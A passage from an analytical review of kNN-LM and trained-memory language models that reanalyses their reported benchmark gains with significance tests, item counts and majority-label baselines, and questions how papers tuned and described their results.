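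Scoring on the classification datasets uses the baseline correction and, where feasible, sets of label words. With these scoring rules, the models without retrieval already reach 50% to 87% on the suite. The comparison should therefore show what retrieval adds beyond the scoring rules, which produced most of the gain from kNN-Prompt.

### Changes of less than a point

The table lists the eleven reasoning tasks and the change in each score, in percentage points, when a model used the Wiki datastore. The scores for Natural Questions and HotpotQA measure word overlap with the correct answer (token-level F1).

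| Task | What a model has to do | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Answer factual questions that people typed into Google | −0.65 | +0.36 | −0.05 |
| HotpotQA | Answer questions that draw on two documents | −0.19 | −0.66 | −0.16 |
| ARC-Challenge | Answer harder school science questions | −3.50 | −0.94 | −0.26 |
| ARC-Easy | Answer easier school science questions | −0.08 | −0.24 | −0.33 |
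| OpenbookQA | Apply elementary science facts | −0.80 | −2.00 | −1.40 |
| MMLU | Answer exam questions in many subjects | −0.54 | −0.35 | −0.11 |
| Winogrande | Work out which of two nouns fits a gap | +0.95 | 0.00 | +0.47 |
| HellaSwag | Choose the most plausible continuation | −0.79 | −1.28 | −0.87 |
| DROP | Count, compare or add facts in a paragraph | −0.25 | −0.53 | −0.24 |
| GSM8K | Solve school mathematics problems | −2.78 | −1.44 | +0.15 |
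| BBH | Solve puzzles, such as counting objects in a list | +1.39 | −0.66 | −0.68 |

Averaging these changes, and the corresponding ones for the nine-dataset suite, gives the following.

| Model | Suite, Wiki | Suite, Math | Reasoning, Wiki | Reasoning, Math |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | +0.7 | −1.4 | −0.7 | −0.8 |
| Llama-3 | +0.1 | 0.0 | −0.7 | −0.4 |
| Mistral | −0.3 | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.4 |

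The direction of the changes mostly fits the claim. Wiki raised 18 of the 27 scores on the suite and lowered 5, while it lowered 27 of the 33 scores on reasoning tasks. But one model gained only 0.7 points, another gained 0.1 and the third lost points, which is too little improvement to count as excelling.

Some of the more specific claims are also not fully supported by the scores. Geng and colleagues write that kNN-LMs did better on most of the nine datasets and about as well on the rest. Yet with Wiki, Llama-3 lost 9.4 points on RTE, and with Math, Llama-2 lost 13.8 points on HYP. They also report a "three-point decrease" from Wiki on the knowledge tasks, which matches only Llama-2's result on ARC-Challenge. Later papers have repeated the conclusion without the numbers. For example, *kNNProxy* (2026) states that kNN-LM "excels on memory-intensive tasks" but is less helpful for multi-step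 reasoning.

### How many items changed

The next table gives the changes on the suite with Wiki as numbers of test items. It omits AG News because the size of its test is unclear. TensorFlow's documentation confirms the size inferred for CB, and Hugging Face's confirms the size inferred for RTE.

| Dataset | Items | Llama-2 | Llama-3 | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 3,000 | −16 | +2 | 0 |
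| CR | 2,000 | +48 | +27 | +5 |
| MR | 2,000 | +12 | +2 | +1 |
| SST-2 | 1,821 | +12 | +9 | −1 |
| RT | 1,066 | +6 | +13 | +8 |
| HYP | 516 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| RTE | 277 | +1 | −26 | 0 |
| CB | 56 | +1 | +4 | −2 |
| Total | 10,736 | +64 | +31 | +12 |

On CB, Llama-2's rise from 50.00% to 51.79% represents one more correct answer, and Llama-3's rise from 64.29% to 71.43% represents four. Mistral got 12 more items right overall, but its average percentage fell because the average gives every dataset equal weight. One CB item therefore counts as much as 54 items from Yahoo Answers, and Mistral's two extra errors on CB outweighed its gains elsewhere.

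Three quarters of the net gain came from CR. Some of CR's reviews come from Amazon, as does some of the text in the datastore, so the gain could reflect adaptation to the language of product reviews as much as any special need for memory.

### Which differences could be more than noise

A test is a sample of the items that its makers could have chosen, and a different sample would have produced slightly different scores. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to allow for this when comparing two models. If the models took separate tests, the standard error of the difference would be

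SE(difference) = √(SE_A² + SE_B²).

For Llama-2 on SST-2, with and without Wiki, this is about 1.2 points, so a gain of 0.66 points could easily be due to chance. But both versions classified the same sentences, and they probably gave most of them the same label. A paired comparison takes this agreement into account and can detect smaller differences.

Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, describe the standard paired test for accuracy, McNemar's test. It ignores the items that both versions get right or both get wrong. If b is the number of items that only the plain model gets right and c the number that only the kNN-LM gets right, the test computes

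χ² = (c − b)² / (b + c).

If retrieval makes no real difference, this value exceeds 3.84 only about 5% of the time. Suppose retrieval corrects 20 answers on SST-2 and spoils 8. The net gain is 12 and χ² is 144/28 = 5.1, so the gain is statistically significant. If it corrects 50 and spoils 38, the net gain is still 12, but χ² is 144/88 = 1.6, which is not significant.

Geng and colleagues report only the scores, so we can calculate c − b but not b + c. We can still work out how many answers could have switched between right and wrong before a given difference stopped being significant.

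| Comparison | Net change | Significant if no more than this many switched |
|---|---|---|
| RTE, Llama-3 with Wiki | −26 of 277 | 176 |
| CR, Llama-2 with Wiki | +48 of 2,000 | 600 |
| CR, Llama-3 with Wiki | +27 of 2,000 | 189 |
| RT, Llama-3 with Wiki | +13 of 1,066 | 44 |
| SST-2, Llama-2 with Wiki | +12 of 1,821 | 37 |
| MR, Llama-2 with Wiki | +12 of 2,000 | 37 |

The loss on RTE is very unlikely to be noise, because chance could explain it only if retrieval had switched nearly two thirds of the answers. Llama-2's gain on CR is probably real too, because chance could explain it only if 600 answers had switched, which is unlikely with a datastore weight of 0.2. We can't tell whether the other four differences are significant without item-level results. Llama-2's loss on HYP with the Math datastore is 71 of 516 items, which is significant however many answers switched.

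None of the differences on CB could pass the test. Even if all four of Llama-3's changes were corrections, four changes in the same direction would happen by chance one time in eight (2 × 0.5⁴). The smallest result that could pass is six changes, all in the same direction.

The usual formulas for error bars are also unreliable on a test this small. In simulated tests with 100 items, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025, *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*) found that the usual 95% intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from 59% to 82% for Llama-3's 40 correct answers out of 56.

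On the reasoning tasks, Llama-2's loss on ARC-Challenge is probably real. The scores fit a test of 1,172 questions, so a loss of 3.5 points is 41 questions. That is statistically significant unless more than 437 answers switched between right and wrong. All three models also lost around a point on HellaSwag, and those losses are probably real too if Geng and colleagues used the full validation set of about 10,000 items.

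Small test sets can also miss real effects. Card and colleagues estimated in 2020 that a new model would have to beat the best SST-2 score by about 1.0 point for a significance test to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. Papers that claimed a new best score typically reported a gain of 0.57 points. Two versions of one model should agree more often than two different models, so comparing a model with and without retrieval may reveal somewhat smaller effects.

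Running many comparisons can produce false positives. Twenty tasks, three models and two datastores make 120 comparisons, and about six would be significant at the 5% level even if retrieval had no effect. Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, corrected for this when reanalysing nine models' MMLU scores and found that three of the eight gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not significant.

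Geng and colleagues ran their significance test on whole scores. They used the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the changes by size to check whether gains or losses dominate. Its p-value is the probability of a result at least as lopsided as the one observed if retrieval made no difference. For Wiki, the p-value was 0.036 on the suite and 0.0007 on the reasoning tasks. For Math, it was 0.661 on the suite and 0.000001 on the reasoning tasks.

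The test apparently treats every combination of model and dataset as a separate observation, since applying it to the 33 pairs of reasoning scores reproduces the p-value of 0.0007. But the observations are not independent, because the three models answered the same items and three of the suite's datasets share a pool of film-review sentences. Averaging the three models first, so that each dataset counts once, gives p-values for Wiki of 0.25 on the suite and 0.02 on the reasoning tasks. The small loss on reasoning tasks is therefore better supported than the gain on the suite.

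### Scores that changed between versions

The published scores for RT and MR differ from those in the 2024 preprint, even for the models without a datastore. Mistral without a datastore scored 75.32% on RT in the preprint and 80.96% in the published version. This 5.6-point change is over seven times the 0.75 points that Wiki adds in the published version.

The apparent effect of retrieval changed too. Wiki lowered five of the six scores on RT and MR in the preprint but raised all six in the published version. The preprint's average changes across the whole suite were +0.5 points for Llama-2, 0.0 for Llama-3 and −0.4 for Mistral. Geng and colleagues nevertheless wrote in the preprint that retrieval improved on the plain model on eight of the nine datasets, and softened this to "most datasets" in the published version.

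Neither version explains the difference, but the published scores suggest that the evaluation procedure strongly affects results. Llama-3 alone gets 77.49% on RT and 84.75% on MR, although the two tests draw on the same pool of sentences and labels. The gap is nearly five standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. A different prompt or set of label words could produce it.

### The right answer among the neighbours

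Retrieval might fail on reasoning tasks only because the search doesn't find the right text. To check this, Geng and colleagues built datastores from the training and test examples of three tasks and ensured that the correct answer was always among the retrieved neighbours. The scores without retrieval in this test match Llama-3's.

| Task | Score without retrieval | Score with the answer among the neighbours | Perplexity without | Perplexity with |
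|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 55.80% | 95.60% | 255.76 | 9.41 |
| Natural Questions | 23.64% | 46.40% | 112.56 | 8.91 |
| HotpotQA | 25.14% | 49.85% | 158.26 | 8.15 |

They conclude that poor retrieval can't fully explain the failures, and that the test places "an upper bound" on how well kNN-LMs can reason. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the low scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA may have little to do with reasoning.

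A neighbour can add at most λ to the probability of a word. Suppose that λ is 0.1, the value they used for Llama-3 elsewhere, and that every neighbour continues with the right word. If the plain model gives the right word a probability of 0.10 and a wrong word 0.30, the mixed probabilities are

- right word: 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.10 = 0.19
- wrong word: 0.1 × 0 + 0.9 × 0.30 = 0.27

The kNN-LM still chooses the wrong word, even though the search was perfect.

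The reported perplexities of 8 to 9 suggest that this is what happened. They are close to the value of about 10 that would result if all the neighbours were right and the plain model gave the correct word almost no probability. The mixed probability of the correct word would then be about 0.1, so it would rank below any word to which the plain model gave a moderate probability. A larger λ would give the same neighbours more influence, so the scores are an upper bound only for these settings.

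This would also explain why OpenbookQA improved so much more than the other two. It is a multiple-choice test, so the model only has to rank the right answer above a few listed alternatives. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the model writes the answer itself, choosing from its whole vocabulary. HotpotQA gained 24.7 points and Natural Questions 22.8. If the difficulty lay in combining facts, HotpotQA should have gained less, since one fact is often enough to answer a question in Natural Questions.

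The OpenbookQA result also shows that a reasoning benchmark is a poor test of reasoning when its answers are in the datastore. The kNN-LM reached 95.6% with the help of stored test items, and retrieving those items requires no reasoning about science.

Geng and colleagues also looked for the best λ on each of six tasks, using the Wiki datastore and a small set of labelled examples. They started at 0.5 and adjusted λ to give the correct answers the highest probability. On OpenbookQA, Natural Questions and HotpotQA, the best value was close to 0, which gives the neighbours almost no weight. It was 0.19 on RT, 0.22 on CR and 0.09 on SST-2.

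This is their most direct evidence that the two groups of tasks differ, but it has gaps. They did not test any entailment or topic datasets. On the sentiment datasets, each label had a set of words, and each step of the search used only the word that was easiest to predict. Raising the probability of a correct label word does not guarantee a better classifier. If the neighbours raised the probability of "great" and "terrible" equally after every review, the correct word would become more probable, but the choice between the two would stay much the same.

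### Why finding both facts is not enough

One of their examples asks which two rivers meet in the town where Copsi, an 11th-century earl of Northumbria, went to live. Answering it requires knowing that Copsi went to York and that the Ouse meets the Foss there. The search finds a passage for each of these facts. It also finds one about a publisher called Two Rivers Press, and that passage continues with the word "founded".

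| Word | Plain model | Neighbours | Mixed equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ouse | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |
| founded | 0.01 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

The plain model gave the right word a slightly higher probability, and retrieval reversed the order. Equal mixing means λ = 0.5, which is higher than in the experiments, but "founded" would be more probable at any λ above 0.083.

A reader could combine the first two passages, but a kNN-LM can't, because the retrieved passages never become part of its input. It uses only the word that follows each stored context and the distance to that context. The model therefore can't use the passage about Copsi to find the one about York, and it can give a passage a high weight just because that passage contains "two rivers".

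In other examples, the plain model answered correctly but adding retrieval led to a wrong answer. When asked which actor from the series *Stargate SG-1* also appeared in an episode of *Twin Peaks*, the plain model correctly named Don S. Davis. The retrieved neighbours covered only the cast of *Stargate*, and the kNN-LM answered Michael Shanks. When asked whether Annie Morton or Terry Richardson was older, the plain model correctly chose Richardson. In the stored news articles, "Terry" was often followed by "Gilliam", so the kNN-LM answered Terry Gilliam, who was not one of the options.

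Some of these errors occur on questions that require a single fact rather than several steps of reasoning. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the model changed its answer from Tesco to Asda with retrieval, because "supermarket giant" preceded "Asda" in a stored article. The mistake shows that similar contexts can have different continuations, which could also cause errors on the tasks that Geng and colleagues call memory-intensive.

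*Can Retriever-Augmented Language Models Reason?* (BehnamGhader, Miret and Reddy, 2022) had already reported a similar weakness. According to Geng and colleagues' summary, it found that similarity search often misses the statements needed for an inference, and that kNN-LMs use them poorly even when the search finds them.

### A sentiment answer from a mathematics textbook

On sentiment, retrieval sometimes helped for reasons unrelated to the review, but in one case it failed to correct a wrong answer. The review fragment calls a film "humorous, artsy, and even cute", in a dark and slightly disturbing way. The label is positive, but Llama-2 answered negative. The prompt ended with "The sentence has a tone that is", and the Wiki datastore returned neighbours that continued with "bitter", "fun" and "honest". The answer stayed negative.

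Retrieval from the mathematics textbooks corrected the prediction. One retrieved passage explained how researchers had coded data, with higher scores indicating a "more positive" response. Another described something as neither bad nor good. The words that followed the matched text, "positive" and "good", raised the score of the correct label, although neither passage was about the film. Geng and colleagues call this coincidental and note that even mathematics textbooks contain many sentences that express sentiment.

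The scores suggest that this was more than an isolated case. On SST-2, the Math datastore changed the number of correct answers by +11, +10 and −1 for the three models, close to Wiki's +12, +9 and −1. Only Wiki contains film reviews, so the gains don't seem to depend on stored text about films. Both datastores may have shifted the balance between positive and negative label words, or the gains may be noise.

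By contrast, relevant text seems to have helped with the customer reviews in CR. Math changed the number of correct answers there by −17, +6 and −1, compared with +48, +27 and +5 for Wiki.

### Longer texts and rare words

Perplexity summarises a model's predictions for every word of a text, so it can improve while most predictions get worse. Suppose a text has ten words and λ is 0.2. For six of them, the plain model gives the correct word a probability of 0.50, but the neighbours all predict other words, so retrieval lowers the probability to 0.40. For the other four, retrieval raises it from 0.01 to 0.05. Perplexity falls by 40% because it depends on ratios, and a fivefold increase affects it much more than a drop of a fifth.

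Wang, Song and colleagues (2023), in *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, found this pattern in real text. Retrieval lowered the perplexity of a small GPT-2 model from 14.8 to 12.6, but raised the probability of the correct token in only 42% of cases. They then had the model continue Wikipedia passages with and without retrieval. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs of continuations, and preferred the version written without retrieval 51% of the time. With so few judgements, the comparison could have missed a modest difference in quality, but automatic measures showed no consistent improvement either.

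The neighbours also became less useful as the text grew longer. Their probabilities spread over more words faster than the plain model's did, perhaps because the model's own text, which the search now used, looked less like the stored articles. Wang and colleagues also found that the λ with the lowest perplexity did not produce the best text. Geng and colleagues tuned λ for perplexity, so their value may not have been the best for their tasks.

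Another study casts doubt on the "great memory" in their title. Khandelwal and colleagues had suggested that a datastore helps most with rare patterns such as names and facts. *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models* (Nishida, Morishita and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-2 XL and Wikipedia text, and found that retrieval mainly improved predictions of common tokens.

| Correct next token | Times in the datastore | Probability from the plain model | Probability from the neighbours | Share of searches that found the token |
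|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeBSD | 6 | 0.320 | 0.029 | 52% |
| recommendation | 966 | 0.309 | 0.016 | 57% |
| song | 67,141 | 0.421 | 0.525 | 99% |

For tokens that occurred fewer than about 100,000 times, the neighbours on average gave the correct token a lower probability than the plain model did, so mixing the two makes the prediction worse for any λ above zero. Tokens with fewer than ten occurrences did not appear among the 1,024 neighbours more than half the time. Their stored vectors were more scattered, with other tokens in between, and compressing the datastore distorted them more.

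Another possible reason retrieval helps more with sentiment than with factual questions is that the answer words are more common, whether or not the task requires reasoning. Sentiment labels are words such as "good" and "great", while the answers in Natural Questions and HotpotQA are often names. Word frequency would not explain the losses on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers.

### Passages in the prompt

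Retrieval can raise scores on reasoning tasks when the retrieved passages are put into the prompt with the question, as many systems do. *ReasonIR* (2025) reports that this raised scores by 3.9 points on MMLU with Llama-3.1-8B, and by 7.1 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. By contrast, mixing in the neighbours' probabilities lowered the MMLU scores of all three models that Geng and colleagues tested.

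*Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks* (2025) found that retrieval improved the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B's results by 10% on MMLU, 14% on GPQA and 19% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Models with up to 70 billion parameters also improved. These systems also used different datastores and search methods, so we can't credit the whole difference to the prompt. But a model that reads the passages can at least carry York over from one passage to the next.

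## What have newer memory systems shown on the same nine datasets?

A kNN-LM has to keep every token of its text in a datastore and search it at each step. In 2025, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University published two systems that replace the datastore with a trained network, and tested both on the nine datasets. Their average scores rose by 2.3 and 5.2 points, compared with at most 0.7 points for the kNN-LMs that Geng and colleagues tested. But nine passages in CB account for three quarters of the 2.3-point gain, and part of the 5.2-point gain seems to come from an unusually low starting score.

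### Training a network to imitate the search

Both systems begin with an ordinary datastore. For each position in a training text, a program finds the most similar contexts elsewhere in the datastore and saves the next-word probabilities P_kNN that they give. A network then learns to output these probabilities without searching. After training, its probabilities P_net replace P_kNN in the mixing formula, and the datastore is no longer needed.

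The training loss has two parts:

loss = β KL(P_kNN ‖ P_net) + (1 − β)(−ln P_net(actual next word)).

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they become more different. The second part is the usual penalty for giving the actual next word a low probability. *Memory Decoder* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets β to 0.5, and *MLP Memory* (Wei, Cao and colleagues, 2025) sets it to 0.4.

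The invented neighbours of "Not a bad film. It was" gave "good" a probability of 0.665, "great" 0.245 and "terrible" 0.090. Suppose the text continued with "great", and the network gives the three words 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. KL is then 0.068 and the second part is 1.20. Moving 0.1 from "terrible" to "good" cuts KL to 0.009 but leaves the second part unchanged, because "great" still has 0.3. The imitation term therefore trains the network to give probability to other likely words of praise too.

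Memory Decoder is a small language model that reads the text alongside the main one, so it works with any model that splits text into the same tokens. MLP Memory is a stack of eight layers that receives only one of the main model's internal vectors. It has about a billion parameters and takes up 4 gigabytes, while Wei and colleagues put a datastore for the same five billion tokens at 40 terabytes.

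### Which datasets drive the averages

Wei and colleagues attached MLP Memory to Mistral-7B-v0.3. They trained it on the mixture of news, encyclopaedia articles and reviews that Shi and colleagues had used as a datastore. They compared it with a kNN-LM, putting the five most relevant documents in the prompt, and training all of Mistral's weights further on the same mixture. The scores are percentages.

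| Dataset | Mistral alone | kNN-LM | Documents in prompt | Further training | MLP Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.21 | 82.15 | 87.20 | 87.09 | 83.19 |
| MR | 75.35 | 76.85 | 83.70 | 82.85 | 79.90 |
| CR | 62.30 | 61.70 | 71.55 | 82.60 | 75.95 |
| RT | 74.95 | 74.95 | 82.36 | 77.48 | 75.42 |
| HYP | 55.42 | 56.78 | 54.65 | 60.65 | 64.15 |
| CB | 69.64 | 71.42 | 57.14 | 57.14 | 76.79 |
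| RTE | 59.57 | 60.28 | 66.43 | 52.71 | 64.62 |
| AG News | 75.95 | 76.13 | 75.64 | 83.10 | 80.28 |
| Yahoo Answers | 56.36 | 56.26 | 58.43 | 51.56 | 57.33 |
| Average | 67.86 | 68.50 | 70.79 | 70.58 | 73.07 |

MLP Memory improved all nine scores and has the highest average, but putting documents in the prompt gave higher scores on five of the datasets. MLP Memory's average is 2.3 points higher almost entirely because of CB, where it got 43 passages right and the model with documents got 32. Without CB, the two averages are 72.6% and 72.5%.

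Documents in the prompt raised scores on all four review datasets by 6 to 9 points and lowered the average of the other five by about a point. The mixture contains film and product reviews, so the documents may have shown Mistral how reviewers state a verdict, much as labelled examples do. On the two entailment datasets, Mistral gave seven fewer correct answers on CB and 19 more on RTE with the documents.

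Further training also beat MLP Memory on the four review datasets and AG News, the five datasets closest in subject to the training mixture. As with GPT-2 large, familiarity with the domain could explain much of the improvement on these datasets without any separate memory.

For the suite, Cao and colleagues trained Memory Decoder only on Wikipedia text. Their base model appears to be GPT-2 small, since its scores match those they list for that model in an appendix. The last column gives the weight of Memory Decoder's probabilities in the mixture.

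| Dataset | Base model | kNN-LM | Memory Decoder | Change in correct items | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 81.98 | 81.98 | 82.43 | +8 | 0.30 |
| MR | 78.40 | 77.95 | 78.35 | −1 | 0.30 |
| CR | 84.40 | 83.80 | 84.35 | −1 | 0.05 |
| RT | 76.54 | 77.95 | 77.30 | +8 | 0.20 |
| HYP | 63.75 | 64.14 | 64.15 | +2 | 0.20 |
| CB | 41.07 | 39.28 | 57.14 | +9 | 0.30 |
| RTE | 52.70 | 52.70 | 55.24 | +7 | 0.60 |
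| AG News | 78.79 | 77.73 | 79.80 | unclear | 0.20 |
| Yahoo Answers | 49.40 | 49.63 | 49.37 | −1 | 0.20 |
| Average | 67.45 | 67.24 | 69.79 | | |

Without CB, the gain shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.6. The review scores hardly moved, while MLP Memory, whose training text included reviews, raised them by up to 13.7 points. The base models also differ, so this is only a hint that the subject of the stored text matters. The kNN-LM changed the average by only +0.6 points in one paper and −0.2 in the other.

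### Unequal tuning

Both teams tuned their own network's weight separately for each dataset but gave the kNN-LM a fixed weight, 0.1 in the comparison with MLP Memory and 0.25 in the comparison with Memory Decoder. Memory Decoder's own weight ranged from 0.05 to 0.60.

Wei and colleagues also tested MLP Memory at different weights on HaluEval, which measures whether a model can detect invented content. On both the dialogue and question-answering parts, accuracy was about seven points lower at a weight of 0.1 than at the best weight. Tuning the weight could therefore explain some of MLP Memory's advantage over the kNN-LM on the nine datasets.

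Both teams report that they chose the weights on each task's validation split, but the 56 CB items and 277 RTE items in the suite are validation splits. Unless the researchers set aside other examples, they chose the weight that worked best on the same items they used to report results. On CB, a weight that happens to correct three more answers adds 5.4 points. Cao and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both name CB and RTE as datasets on which their systems do particularly well.

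### Scores that a single answer would earn

Some scores in these tables recur exactly, and several equal what a program would get by giving the same answer to every item.

| Dataset | Correct items | Systems with this score | Matching single answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTE | 146 of 277 | GPT-2 small, alone and as a kNN-LM; Mistral after further training | The more common label |
| HYP | 331 of 516 | GPT-2 small as a kNN-LM, with LoRA and with Memory Decoder; Mistral with MLP Memory | Probably the more common label |
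| CB | 23 of 56 | GPT-2 small alone | "True" |
| CB | 28 of 56 | GPT-2 small after further training | "False" |

(LoRA is a cheaper form of further training that adjusts only a small set of added weights.)

The match on RTE is exact, since Talman and Chatzikyriakidis report that its more common label makes up 52.7% of items. For HYP, the evidence is indirect because neither team gives the class sizes. Four systems built on two very different models each got exactly 331 of the 516 items right. After further training on Wikipedia, GPT-2 small got 186 right, one more than the 185 that each of those systems got wrong. We would expect these counts if the classes had 331 and 185 items, and further training had switched the model from nearly always giving one label to nearly always giving the other.

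If that is correct, MLP Memory gained 8.7 points on HYP, its second-largest gain, because it stopped distinguishing partisan texts from neutral ones. But a model can also reach 331 correct answers with a mixture of labels, so only a count of the labels each system gave would show which happened.

On CB, Memory Decoder gets 32 answers right, nine more than the base model but only four more than a program that always answers "false". Five of the nine extra correct answers could therefore come from a switch from mostly "true" to mostly "false". This seems a more likely explanation than stored knowledge, because Wikipedia articles contain little that would help a model judge whether a speaker is committed to a clause.

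The scoring rule can cause such switches. After further training on Wikipedia, GPT-2 small fell from 49.4% to 24.4% on Yahoo Answers and from 63.8% to 36.0% on HYP. Cao and colleagues call this forgetting but trace much of it to dividing each label's probability by a baseline. Words such as "politics" and "technology" are common on Wikipedia, so the training raised their baseline probabilities, which lowered the scores of the matching labels. With raw probabilities, GPT-2 small lost only 3.7 points on Yahoo Answers and 3.1 on HYP.

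### Base scores that differ more than the methods

Geng and colleagues report 81.90% on CR for Mistral-7B without a datastore, while Wei and colleagues report 62.30% for version 0.3 of the same model. The 19.6-point gap is larger than any change MLP Memory produced. Even with MLP Memory, the newer version scored 75.95%, about six points below the plain model in the earlier paper.

Mistral-7B-v0.3 is unlikely to be that bad at judging product reviews, since GPT-2 small scored 84.40% with less than a fiftieth of the parameters. The low score more plausibly comes from the evaluation procedure. In Shi and colleagues' experiments, dividing by the baseline alone raised GPT-2 large's CR score by 16.6 points. Wei and colleagues also divided by the baseline, so the difference may come from the prompt or the label words.

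A low base score leaves more room for improvement. Adding documents to the prompt, LoRA, further training and MLP Memory all raised Mistral's CR score, by 9 to 20 points. These methods differ so much that they may simply be correcting the same fault in how the model's probabilities become labels. GPT-2 small started 22 points higher than Mistral on CR, and Memory Decoder did not improve its score. Leaving out CR and HYP reduces MLP Memory's average gain from 5.2 points to 3.5.

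### One suite, several descriptions

Researchers have also disagreed about what the suite measures. Geng et al. saw the datasets as tests of memory, while Cao et al. and Wei et al. used them to check that an added memory does not damage a model's general abilities.

Wei and colleagues go further and call RTE and CB "reasoning-intensive". A higher RTE score would then show that memory helps with reasoning, rather than with memory tasks, as it would under Geng and colleagues' description. Wei and colleagues also say the gains were especially pronounced on RTE and CB, but CR and HYP improved more. MLP Memory's average gain was 6.1 points on the two entailment datasets and 5.9 on the five they class as sentiment, so the results give no reason to treat the two groups differently.

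Researchers also classify HYP differently. Shi and colleagues place it under "Sentiment and Partisanship", and Wei and colleagues place it under sentiment. Cao and colleagues, several of whom also worked on MLP Memory, list it as textual entailment, although its items are single news texts with no hypothesis to judge.

Results on question answering make the division between memory and reasoning even less clear. Geng and colleagues counted Natural Questions and HotpotQA as reasoning tasks and found that kNN-LMs did not help with them. MLP Memory raised the share of exactly correct answers on HotpotQA by 3.2 points for Mistral and 3.0 for Llama-2, and on Natural Questions by 4.6 points for Mistral and 3.9 for Llama-2. Adding documents to the prompt raised Mistral's HotpotQA score by 8.8 points but lowered Llama-2's by 3.1. The effect of a memory therefore depends on the system and the base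 model as well as the task.

### When the store contains labelled examples

Some systems, like the gzip classifier, retrieve labelled training examples instead of ordinary text, so a near-duplicate of the test item can supply the answer. For example, most of RT's test sentences are probably in MR's training set, so a system that stored MR's training examples could answer those items by copying the labels.

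Chen, Ou and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-augmented Prompt Learning for Pre-trained Foundation Models*, tested a method named RetroPrompt with 16 labelled examples per class, few enough to make near-duplicates unlikely. RetroPrompt stores the examples and, during training, gives more weight to those whose neighbours' labels would give the wrong prediction. It also adds vectors from similar examples to the model's input and mixes the neighbours' labels into the final prediction.

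| Version of RetroPrompt | SST-2 | CR | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 93.9% | 91.9% | 71.1% |
| Without neighbours' labels in the prediction | 93.2% | 91.2% | 70.4% |
| Without added vectors | 92.4% | 91.0% | 70.1% |
| Without neighbours during training | 92.0% | 90.2% | 68.8% |

Looking up labels for the final prediction added 0.7 points on each dataset. On CR, that equals the standard deviation across different samples of training examples. The other two uses of retrieval, in training and in the input, contributed more, so most of RetroPrompt's benefit seems to come from them rather than from copying labels.

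Chen and colleagues also calculated the memorisation score that Zheng and Jiang had used on SST-2. It averaged 0.032 for RetroPrompt and 4.597 for ordinary fine-tuning, and they conclude that RetroPrompt relies less on memorisation. But the score measures how much an example affects the model through its weights, and RetroPrompt also keeps every labelled example in its store.

With a full training set, the gains on the suite's entailment datasets were also small. *kNN-CM* (Bhardwaj, Li and colleagues, 2023) mixed a trained RoBERTa classifier's predictions with the labels of the nearest training examples. This raised the score on CB from 91.07% to 92.86%, or one more correct item, and on RTE from 77.98% to 79.42%, or four more.

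They tried 13 weights and 10 numbers of neighbours, and appear to have chosen the best combination on the same validation items they report. One of the weights was 0.001, which leaves the classifier almost unchanged, so the best combination was very unlikely to score lower than the classifier alone. Gains of one and four items are therefore weak evidence that the neighbours helped.

On ANLI, the best settings gave about 99% of the weight to between one and four neighbours. The search finds these neighbours by comparing vectors from the trained classifier, which tend to be close together when the classifier treats two items alike. The neighbours' labels therefore depend heavily on what the classifier has already learned about entailment, so the result does not show that looking up similar items solves ANLI.

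### Memory Decoder at a larger scale

In *Memory Decoder at Scale* (July 2026), Wei, Cao and colleagues replaced the suite with 17 other benchmarks. They trained memories of up to 6.9 billion parameters and attached them to Pythia, a family of openly available language models. The table gives the average gain in percentage points when the memory was the same size as the base model.

| Benchmarks | 1.4 billion | 2.8 billion | 6.9 billion |
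|---|---|---|---|
| Seven general tasks, such as school science and WinoGrande | +1.2 | +1.3 | +1.1 |
| Eight knowledge tasks, such as TriviaQA and HotpotQA | +2.1 | +2.2 | +1.8 |
| Two tests of false or invented claims | +1.1 | +0.3 | +1.7 |

The largest single gain was on TriviaQA, a set of factual questions, where the 2.8-billion-parameter model's score rose from 8.3% to 17.1%. The knowledge group also includes MMLU and HotpotQA, which Geng and colleagues had counted as reasoning tasks.

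Some scores improved outside factual questions. They rose by 1.7 to 3.3 points on WinoGrande and by 1.0 to 3.4 points on GPQA's science questions, but the base models scored about 24% or 25% on GPQA, no better than guessing among four options. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, scores stayed below 25% with and without the memory. These models were too weak for GPQA or LogiQA to show whether memory helps with reasoning.

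Wei and colleagues paired the 6.9-billion-parameter memory with a Pythia model of only 410 million parameters. The combination averaged 37.34%, slightly more than Pythia-12B's 37.24%. They conclude that long-term memory need not share its parameters with reasoning. But the memory started as a copy of Pythia-6.9B and was then trained on another 300 billion tokens. Pythia-6.9B alone scores 36.30%, so the memory may provide most of the reasoning ability as well as the facts.

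They did include a control that the tests on the nine datasets lacked. For biology and law, they trained a second model of the same size on the same text in the ordinary way, without teaching it to imitate a retriever, and attached it in place of the memory.

| Attached to Qwen3-1.7B | Biology | Law |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 5.39 | 26.86 |
| Ordinary language model | 13.00 | 29.10 |
| Memory | 23.21 | 30.78 |

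The ordinary model's gain was 43% of the memory's on biology and 57% on law, so a good part of the benefit comes from attaching any model trained on the subject. The biology memory also trained on text from the same collection of tasks as its test, which may explain why its gain was so much larger.

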